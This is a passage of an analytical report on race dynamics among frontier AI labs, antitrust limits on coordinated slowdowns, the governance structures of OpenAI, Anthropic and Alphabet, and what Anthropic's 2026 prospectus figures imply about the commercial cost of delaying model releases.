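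Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found a milder effect among commercial labs. In the model, three labs decide how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance at a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. Gan made safety research 25% more productive. If the labs had kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would have fallen from 75% to 63%, but they sped up, and it fell only to 66%.

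Safety research still helps in Gan's model, though less than it would if nobody reacted to it. It can do net harm only if competitors are holding back because of the danger. A company that already releases everything it builds has less room to respond by taking more risk.

Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. When enmity is high, a capable competitor that has fallen behind may gamble to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support, since its human players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind. A simplified game is weak evidence about executives, but it gives some reason to watch the labs that are losing ground.

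### Competitors that keep selling

Competition among frontier AI labs has no obvious end point. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, counted at least five frontier labs and said that their models overtook one another on some benchmark every week. A lab in second place still has customers and can take the lead the following month.

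In the Armstrong model, this amounts to a lower e, which measures how much a team loses by coming second. In the two-team example with µ = 1 and no information, halving e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. The predicted risk therefore depends heavily on that loss, which could grow if one lab's AI sped up its own research so much that nobody else could catch up.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that earn profits continuously, rather than a single winner. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, up to a maximum speed of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g < 1. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The disaster occurs at rate λ, taken here as constant. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress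 lowers them at a smaller rate β.

Profits grow at α − β if both firms race and at g(α − β) if both keep pace with safety. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth, and the firms race when λ is smaller than this. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α, so slowing alone is worthwhile only when λ is larger than that. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two thresholds for λ are 0.5 and 1.

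Between the thresholds, the firms may either race or hold back. Both would earn more by holding back, but neither wants to unless the other does. This middle zone is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists because each firm's progress takes profit from the other. Above the upper threshold, constant racing is no longer stable, and even firms that care only about profit have reason to be cautious. But they would have to recognize the danger first, and a lab that thinks λ is small will race whatever its true value is.

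Knowing a rival's position helps a team decide when to gamble in a one-off race, but in continuing competition it lets a firm notice and respond when its rival breaks a truce. Fudenberg and Koh found that a truce is harder to sustain when firms keep new models internal for a long time, because a firm that breaks the truce can build a large lead before anyone notices. This is a good argument for labs to disclose what their internal models can do, even if they don't sell those models.

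*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop permanently but may doubt that their rival is rational. When trust in the rival's rationality is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

### Customers and liability

None of these models includes a customer who leaves after a bad experience. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers a lab that supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses money. Investing in safety lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from its rivals. The agencies therefore invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom.

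The lab, however, may invest too little in safety, because its safety work benefits every agency but it negotiates fees with each one separately and captures only part of the benefit. Fiercer competition among the agencies can also reduce total safety spending by shrinking the profits that pay for it. Tsoy deliberately left out catastrophic risks, so the favourable result covers only ordinary failures.

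Customers have little reason to pay to protect strangers. Companies also have less reason to prevent harms that appear late or are hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Liability can fill part of the gap. Armstrong and colleagues did not include it, but it is easy to add to their model. Suppose a team that causes a disaster must also pay a fine f, measured on the same scale as the other payoffs. If teams know nothing about capability, the safety level becomes

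s = [µ(1 + f)/n + f]/(e + f),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 and f = 0.5, safety rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 17%. This works only if the company can actually pay the fine, which rules out the largest catastrophes.

### What an agreement could achieve

The natural solution for competitors stuck in a race that none of them wants is to agree to slow down. In Gan's main example, a common rule that limits every lab's capability research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6% and lengthens the period of fastest development from 18 months to 69. If just one of the three labs slows to that pace, the others also slow somewhat, but the risk falls only to 57%. This result is discouraging for the idea of a race to the top, at least on speed.

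Risk in the model also rises with the number of racing labs, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. But Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The results therefore illustrate how much coordination could matter and are not forecasts. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%.

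### What antitrust law lets labs agree on

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price fixing almost automatically, but they judge many other forms of cooperation under the "rule of reason", which means weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Competition law leaves labs considerable room to cooperate on safety. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists useful forms of cooperation, including joint safety tests, reports of accidents and near misses, shared safety methods and common technical standards. Several large labs already exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. The legal risk grows when companies limit output, fix prices, divide up markets or share commercially sensitive plans. Felstead's list also includes an agreed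 pause, which closely resembles a limit on output.

Agreements on speed reduce risk the most in Gan's model, but the law treats them most strictly. It is most lenient toward shared safety research, whose benefits competitors may partly offset by moving faster.

An agreement between labs on the pace of development may violate antitrust law even if its motive is safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids led to unsafe work. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argued that this decision may stop courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition. Most of the experts on the panel opposed a special exemption for AI but thought official guidance would help. A lab can ask the Justice Department for a business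 review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement.

Labs currently have little general antitrust guidance on working together. The Mercatus Center noted that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have withdrawn their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, and asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller nevertheless argues that existing law gives labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

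AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the companies' sincerity, and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

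They may be right, but the request is weak evidence either way. In the middle zone of Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms earn more if they both hold back, so a lab that cared only about profit could ask for the same exemption as one that feared a catastrophe. The terms of a proposal would be better evidence. Limits that apply only to the most powerful models and expire when safeguards improve would be easier to defend than limits that also burden smaller challengers or cover prices.

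Labs also face legal risk if they appear to have already reached an agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes a lawsuit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying subscribers.

A law setting the limits would largely avoid this problem, because the labs would be obeying the government instead of a private deal. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. It provides for safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that under such an accord each lab would still gain as much as before by speeding up.

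## What the companies' legal structures require of them

A lab can try to bind itself in advance, without waiting for an accord or a law, by giving someone the legal power to refuse a profitable release. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their legal structures in roughly this way. How much these structures restrain the companies depends on who can stop a release, who can remove that person, and who can sue if the company ignores its mission.

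| | Alphabet | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Ordinary corporation | PBC under a nonprofit foundation | PBC with a trust that elects most directors |
| Who can stop a release | Executives or the board | Executives, the board or the foundation's safety committee | Executives or the board, and in one situation the trust |
| Who can remove them | The board removes executives, and shareholders remove directors | The board removes executives, and the foundation removes directors | The board removes executives, and the trust removes most directors |
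| Who can sue over the mission | Nobody | Larger shareholders, or a state attorney general if the foundation neglects its purpose | Larger shareholders, and a few parties named in the trust agreement |

The Future of Life Institute lists Google DeepMind simply as part of a for-profit company. DeepMind says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, but nothing obliges the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent, to pursue that mission. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control just over half of Alphabet's votes, so in practice they choose the board. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for more legal independence and that Google had turned them down.

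Alphabet's ordinary corporate structure doesn't require it to be reckless. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest. Alphabet's board could hold back a dangerous model for a year, and a shareholder who sued over the lost sales would probably lose. A shareholder who sued because the board had released the model too early would probably lose too.

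### What a public benefit corporation has to do

The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law does not rank these three. In a hypothetical case, delaying a model by three months would cost $5 billion and reduce the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. A board that weighed these effects could lawfully choose either to delay the model or to release it.

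Public benefit corporation (PBC) status allows directors to put caution ahead of profit but does not require them to. This has some value because it protects them from investors who would have preferred higher profits. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review's 2025 survey of AI law, notes that scholars consider the form nearly redundant, since the business judgment rule already protects most such decisions in an ordinary corporation.

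Enforcement is weak mainly because the people the mission is meant to protect cannot sue. Under Delaware law, only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less, can sue over the balancing duty. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough, so going public made it much easier to bring a case. Such cases are still hard to win because the courts defer to directors here too. Stockholders also have little reason to complain that a company took a profitable risk with other people's safety.

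A Delaware public benefit corporation must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* objects that Delaware sets no measurable standard and that the reports need not be public. Anthropic goes beyond the minimum by publishing a *2026 Public Benefit Report*, with closing commentary from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and promising a new report every year. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith", but the company still chose the goals against which it measures itself.

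A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023 and quietly stopped being one in May 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute. It kept describing itself in court as a benefit corporation for about another year.

### OpenAI and the attorneys general

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. Usually only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. Musk, an early funder, sued OpenAI anyway, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California were the officials with the clearest authority over its restructuring.

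In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to release its business from the nonprofit's control, saying that it needed the change to raise more money. *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter from critics, argued that the plan was illegal and asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In May 2025 the nonprofit announced that it would keep control. OpenAI restructured that October, after both attorneys general agreed not to oppose it. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.

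On safety, these terms go further than PBC law. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) criticizes OpenAI's arrangement from the investors' side. In their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the two legal scholars write that OpenAI's directors must ignore investors entirely on safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the group and, according to the terms Delaware's attorney general announced, can halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.

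The foundation's ability to guard the mission depends largely on how independent it is from the business. At the time of the restructuring, the same people sat on both boards except for Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the safety committee. The foundation also held a stake in the business worth about $130 billion, and will receive more shares if the company reaches a certain valuation. It has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against AI risks. A delay that lowered OpenAI's value would leave the foundation with less to spend on both, which gives it a financial reason to avoid one.

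The terms may not last either. Fried told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should the structure make it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. If the attorneys general agreed, outsiders would have few ways to object.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement is harder to follow because it separates voting power from financial stakes. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes five classes of common stock.

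| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Investors, including the public | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

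The trust fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board, and the general vote fills the other three. If every other stockholder opposed the founders in that vote, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. The founders' votes would be split in the same proportion as the ordinary shareholders' only if the founders could not form a majority among themselves, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch.

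Public investors therefore bought a claim on Anthropic's profits with almost no say in how the company earns them. If Anthropic puts revenue ahead of safety in the next few years, it can't plausibly blame a shareholder vote. Investors could still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money.

The founders' control is meant to be temporary. Once most of them have left and the Class F stock is gone, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. A hostile buyer could then replace only about a third of the directors each year.

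None of these votes decides whether to release a model. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) used the filing and Anthropic's safety framework to trace who does. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plan can go ahead. The board and the trust must both approve the assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the risks that other companies' systems already pose.

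A second opinion is sensible there, because a company in a race will find the argument tempting. But the rule comes from Anthropic's own framework, which the company can rewrite. In other cases, a trustee who thought a model was dangerous would have to work through the board. The trust could replace its directors, and the new majority could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. This might change the company's direction over a year, but it would be a poor way to stop a launch that was only days away.

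### When the trust can be overruled

The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is less secure than it looks, because one of the four is a "designated" seat. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网. The trust can therefore fill only three seats freely, and the founders can also fill three.

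Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, which can challenge the trust. She is a founder of Anthropic, its president and the chief executive's sister. Nasdaq normally expects such committees to be independent, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls its board, so she is allowed to serve.

A vacancy has a similar effect. Just before the filing, a user of the forum LessWrong called loops pointed out in the post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that one of the trust's directors had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him. This left three directors on each side, and the charter at the time had the chief executive break ties. The seat was still empty in late October.

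Stockholders may also be able to remove the trust. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust's designers explained that a supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise over time. Fried and Reiter (May 2026) called this a "kill switch" that lets investors end the trust and dismiss the directors it appointed.

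Both accounts predate the stock market listing, but the October filing still provides for the possibility that Class T stock will cease to exist. Who could eliminate it depends on whether the founders' 50.1% counts in the vote. If it does, no supermajority is possible without the founders, so they largely control the decision. If it doesn't, the largest outside investors decide.

Fried and Reiter think the switch is a strength. They cite Ben & Jerry's as a warning. The ice cream maker kept an independent board to guard its social mission after Unilever bought it, and they say the board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of its mission. Someone worried about catastrophic risk would see the switch differently, because it is most likely to matter when the trust is costing investors a great deal of money, which is also when the trust may be doing its job. Anthropic's designers were evidently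 worried both that the trustees might use their power foolishly, as Fried and Reiter fear, and that they might have too little of it.

Outsiders can do little if the trustees are passive. To sue to enforce the trust agreement, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and must keep them throughout the lawsuit, according to Sharma. Someone who bought at the November listing could not qualify until late 2027, and would need a stake worth tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' company can also sue, but they are mostly the parties whose conduct would be in question.

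### Employees and cloud partners with shares

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" to describe how listed companies lose their social commitments. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a responsible company and run it for more profit. Small shareholders may dislike the plan, but each sells because one vote won't decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep control therefore cut the commitments before a bidder appears.

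The founders' votes and the trust make such a takeover nearly impossible at Anthropic. The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that the labs have guarded against the wrong people.

1. A young AI company needs scarce researchers and enormous computing power, and cannot pay for all of it in cash.
2. It pays partly in shares. An employee on a plain salary would want a stable employer, but one with shares gains a lot if a risky strategy succeeds.
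3. Employees and cloud providers can cripple the company by leaving or by cutting off its computers, which ordinary investors cannot do.
4. Rules that protect the board from shareholders do nothing to protect it from them.

The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". Its main evidence is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman. The board had no shareholders and no duty to make a profit. But employees threatened to leave in large numbers for Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing and had offered them all jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Three months later, employees could sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

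The chapter describes its account of motives as speculative. Employees may have backed Altman because they trusted him, or because they thought the board had handled the dismissal badly. The episode is much better evidence for the third and fourth steps than for the second, since it shows that employees and a cloud partner, whatever their reasons, could defeat a board with full legal authority.

Anthropic has the same problem. If the nominating committee rejects the trust's choice for the designated seat, employees cast the deciding vote, and many of them own shares whose price might fall if the trust prevailed. They might still side with the trust, since many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI. According to the S-1, Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares. But a partner can influence the company in other ways. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on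 Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets.

One remedy in the chapter is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But a board that had already drifted could manipulate the goals, and a grant that pays out after three years would do little about dangers that take ten to appear. The chapter also suggests bonds that a company need not repay if it keeps its social promises, with the caveat that too few investors would probably want them.

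### Does the structure change what a company does?

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The three companies have different structures, and OpenAI has changed its own twice. If structure mattered much, their conduct should have differed too. Lévesque concludes that it did not, and that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market", resolving any tension in favour of financial interest.

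The comparison is a good idea, but three companies are a small sample, and they differ in much more than their legal form. The report's introduction relies heavily on how much capital the companies need. This shows that they are under pressure, but not that they gave way to it in a particular decision.

The companies' decisions have been mixed, so "any tension" in Lévesque's conclusion is too strong. OpenAI's reversal in November 2023 fits the conclusion well. Its retreat in May 2025 fits less well, because the nonprofit kept control that the company had wanted to end, though it took outside pressure. Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon over contract terms put government business at risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* suggests that the two companies' structures may help explain why they respond differently to such contracts.

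The report's abstract makes the narrower claim that structure alone does not force a company to live up to its mission. This seems right, since nothing in Anthropic's charter would have made its founders refuse a customer, even though they could do so without fear of losing a shareholder vote.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the structure was meant to give directors the right accountability and incentives to balance profit and mission at "key junctures", when a decision has consequences far beyond the company. It doesn't promise that the mission will always take priority. Anthropic also calls the structure an experiment and defends its escape clauses as a way to stay flexible if circumstances change. OpenAI says its mission and commercial success advance together under its new structure. That is reasonable for most products, but the safety committee's veto matters only when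 the two conflict.

Legal scholars Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's board already have one, so the change would mainly affect their rivals and any company that later wanted to abolish its committee.

Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put mission above profit, but also sees new openings for shareholder activism and securities law. Anthropic's prospectus describes how the company tests a model before release and says it may delay or withhold the model based on the results. If that description were materially false, investors who lost money could sue without having to prove anything about the benefit of humanity. They could not sue on that basis if Anthropic described its process accurately and then released a dangerous model.

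## What revenue figures and the Anthropic prospectus show about release pressure

A prospectus is better evidence about commercial pressure than a company's blog because false statements in it can cost the company money. Under US securities law, people who buy the shares can sue the company over a materially misleading statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that the regulator does not vouch for the contents, so the threat of lawsuits is the main safeguard. Figures for past quarters are the most reliable part, and statements about the future need more caution.

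### Fast growth and a small operating loss

Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. The table uses figures from the company's filings, as reported by Nolan and by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating expenses | Operating result |
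|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's third-quarter loss looks worse than it was because it includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. That charge grew because the company had become more valuable. Excluding the donation charges and stock-based pay, Anthropic reported an operating margin of 15%, down from 19% the quarter before.

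Revenue growth is the more worrying figure for investors, falling from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz blames a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', as users disliked several versions of its Opus model and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. He also mentions data-retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model and a possible summer lull. According to Nolan, price cuts on new versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. If Mowshowitz is right, a few months of weaker models were enough to slow growth noticeably.

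### Computing bills that do not shrink with sales

Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of fixed computing commitments at June 30, 2026. A November 10 filing put the total at $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Later totals such as this one add leases and contracts signed after September, so the difference does not measure one quarter's growth.

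The payment schedule matters more than the total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It projects payments of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If that sum includes the first year's payments, the rest averages about $117 billion a year, or 1.7 times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic's revenue therefore has to keep growing for several years just to cover the commitments it has already signed.

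At least $276.2 billion of the total goes to three cloud companies. Google's share is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110 billion and Microsoft's is about $45 billion. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as the suppliers deliver. A late model therefore would not postpone the payments, though a late data center would.

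Fixed costs make profits much more sensitive to sales. Take an imaginary lab with quarterly sales of $20 billion and costs of $17 billion, whose sales then fall by 10%. If it can cut its costs in proportion, its profit falls from $3 billion to $2.7 billion. If all its costs are fixed, its profit falls to $1 billion, so it has much more reason to worry about a weak quarter.

Anthropic could pay more for flexible computing capacity. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which it says cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. It plans to replace these commitments with cheaper long-term capacity, much of it through its own dedicated infrastructure, Anthropic Direct. Each long-term contract makes models cheaper to run, but Anthropic would lose more money if it decided to run fewer of them.

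Anthropic is under pressure to release models because it needs sales to rise every year, but the commitments don't force it to release a particular model on a particular day. It can survive a delay, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the November share sale added tens of billions more. Researchers can also use chips that customers leave idle.

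### What a month's delay might cost

New models quickly replace old ones in Anthropic's sales. Models that Anthropic released in the six months to September 30 brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, which is at least $13.6 billion, or about $4.5 billion a month.

A month's delay would probably cost much less than $4.5 billion, because many customers would simply have gone on using the older version. If every customer upgraded on launch day, new versions would bring in 100% of revenue, even if nobody would have left over a delay. The 80% figure mainly measures how fast customers upgrade. To get from there to the cost of a delay, let f be the share of that spending that Anthropic would lose outright, instead of keeping it on older models:

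cost of a one-month delay = f × $4.5 billion.

The table compares this cost with Anthropic's third-quarter adjusted operating profit, about $2.5 billion at a 15% margin, and its $146.6 billion of cash and credit.

| Share lost (f) | Revenue lost | As a share of the quarter's adjusted profit | As a share of cash and credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.45 billion | 18% | 0.3% |
| 25% | $1.1 billion | 44% | 0.8% |
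| 50% | $2.3 billion | 89% | 1.5% |

Even at 50%, the loss is small compared with the company's reserves, but it would wipe out most of a quarter's adjusted profit. Executives planning for the next ten years could easily accept that, but those who have to report results to the stock market in six weeks might not.

These figures illustrate the scale and are not an estimate, since the values of f are guesses. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic held back all the recent versions for the same month, and delaying only one would cost less. It assumes that sales are level, that older models keep their prices and that costs don't fall when sales do. The last assumption is fairly realistic for a company with fixed computing contracts. Finally, it assumes that the effects end with the month, but a customer that rebuilds its software around a rival's model may never come back, and one that only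 postpones a project will spend the money later.

There are some reasons to think f is low. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) credits Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with 54% of the enterprise coding market and argues that customers have built it too deeply into their systems to replace it easily. The note estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months but that switching costs last. Anthropic also bought expensive short-term computing, which suggests that demand exceeded the capacity it had arranged. If so, customers using older models might have filled much of the same capacity.

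The third-quarter result is ambiguous. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion during what Mowshowitz considers a bad spell for Anthropic's models, so customers were not leaving in large numbers. But slower growth also hurts a company, and the example does not account for it.

The value of f also depends on what other labs do. It should be highest in the month after a rival launches a better model. If all the labs waited together, customers would have no better model to switch to, and most of the loss would be postponed spending. The game theory models describe this race, and the revenue figures allow a rough estimate of what waiting costs a lab.

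Anthropic describes speed as necessary for its commercial survival. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic's business plan centers on "closing the loop", meaning that its models help build their successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. That puts even more pressure on internal development than on releases, because a lab could delay a public launch for safety reasons and still use the model to develop the next one faster.

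### OpenAI and Google face different pressures

OpenAI probably has less room to delay releases. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, and lost sales would add to the shortfall that investors are already funding. By August it had also fallen behind Anthropic in annualized revenue, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), although Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter. OpenAI should go public in 2027, according to Parekh's *Anthropic's S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* (2026). A company about to sell shares has a strong reason to show growth beforehand, and the most obvious way to do that is to release a successful new model.

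As a private company, OpenAI doesn't have to publish the share of its revenue that comes from recent models, and Anthropic's 80% may be a poor guide to it. ChatGPT subscribers pay the same monthly amount whichever model answers. A late model would reduce this revenue only if subscribers cancelled or fewer people signed up, so OpenAI's consumer revenue is probably less sensitive to a short delay than revenue from metered business use. The prospectus OpenAI will have to file before listing should make the comparison easier.

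Of the frontier labs, Google least needs revenue from its AI models. Its parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from a business that existed long before chatbots. Google also earns money when a rival does well, since Anthropic has promised to pay Google's cloud business $121.3 billion. Google could delay a new Gemini model for months and still pay its bills.

Google may still hurry, because a competitor's better chatbot threatens the search engine that brings in much of its profit. If Google cuts testing time or loosens its safety rules as readily as OpenAI and Anthropic do, their need for cash can't be the main explanation, and better-funded labs would not be much more careful. If Google is clearly slower to do so, the need for cash probably matters a good deal.

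### Safety as an attraction and as an expense

Anthropic tells investors that its "safety-focused positioning" attracts enterprise customers, but also warns that safety measures may delay releases and slow its growth. These can both be true, because a reputation for caution may win contracts even if each cautious act loses sales. But a company that cared only about profit would then try to keep that reputation while spending as little as possible, and would cut back on precautions that customers can't see.

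The filing describes one concrete case in which Anthropic delayed pre-training a new frontier model by more than a month while it strengthened its defenses against theft of model weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The weights are the numbers the model learns, and a thief who copied them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

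This is better evidence that Anthropic will accept delays for safety than any statement of principle, because the delay has already happened, the company disclosed it in a document that exposes it to lawsuits, and few customers would have noticed if Anthropic had gone ahead. But the weights are also the most valuable thing the company owns, and a competitor who stole them could sell the same product without paying to develop it. A lab with no interest in public safety might therefore have accepted the same delay.

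The cost of this delay is also uncertain. A month lost before pre-training need not delay launch by a month, because the company can shorten later stages, and it can use the idle chips for other work in the meantime. The table above gives the cost of delaying finished models, so it doesn't show what this delay cost. A delay that protected only outsiders, such as extra weeks spent on a safeguard against biological weapons, would be better evidence of Anthropic's priorities.

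### Do customers reward safety?

Anthropic claims that its safety-focused reputation attracts enterprises, but it is the seller, so independent support for the claim would come from its customers.

Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos only to selected partners because of the model's hacking abilities. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) thought that this approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". That is plausible, since security chiefs have to worry about what a supplier's model might do to their company's network. But the expert was predicting how buyers would react, not reporting what they bought. Security chiefs are also unusual customers, because their job is to care about this kind of risk.

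Buyers who spoke about money sounded more worried about the price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cited a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the household-appliance company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating".

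Buyers may still care about safety even if price dominates the conversation. A purchasing department may rule out every supplier that fails a security review and then choose the cheapest of those that pass. A lab would then have to meet the minimum safety standard to win the contract, but would gain little by exceeding it.

Anthropic's sales figures don't show how much of its customers' spending reflects trust in its caution, better code, or the difficulty of leaving. Rijo reports that by the end of September, Anthropic had more than 1,900 customers that had each brought in over $1 million in the previous year, including about 250 that had each brought in over $10 million. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, which means, roughly, that customers it already had a year earlier were now spending nine times as much. If weaker models caused the third-quarter slowdown, that suggests performance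 matters a great deal, since Anthropic's reputation for safety did not prevent the slowdown.

A convincing test would have to vary safety while holding quality and price steady. A researcher could ask corporate buyers to choose between two otherwise similar models and measure how much more they would pay for the one with stronger protections for people outside their company. Contract data could also help, for instance if it showed that a lab lost business because it dropped a safeguard its customers never encountered.

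### What a risk factor can show

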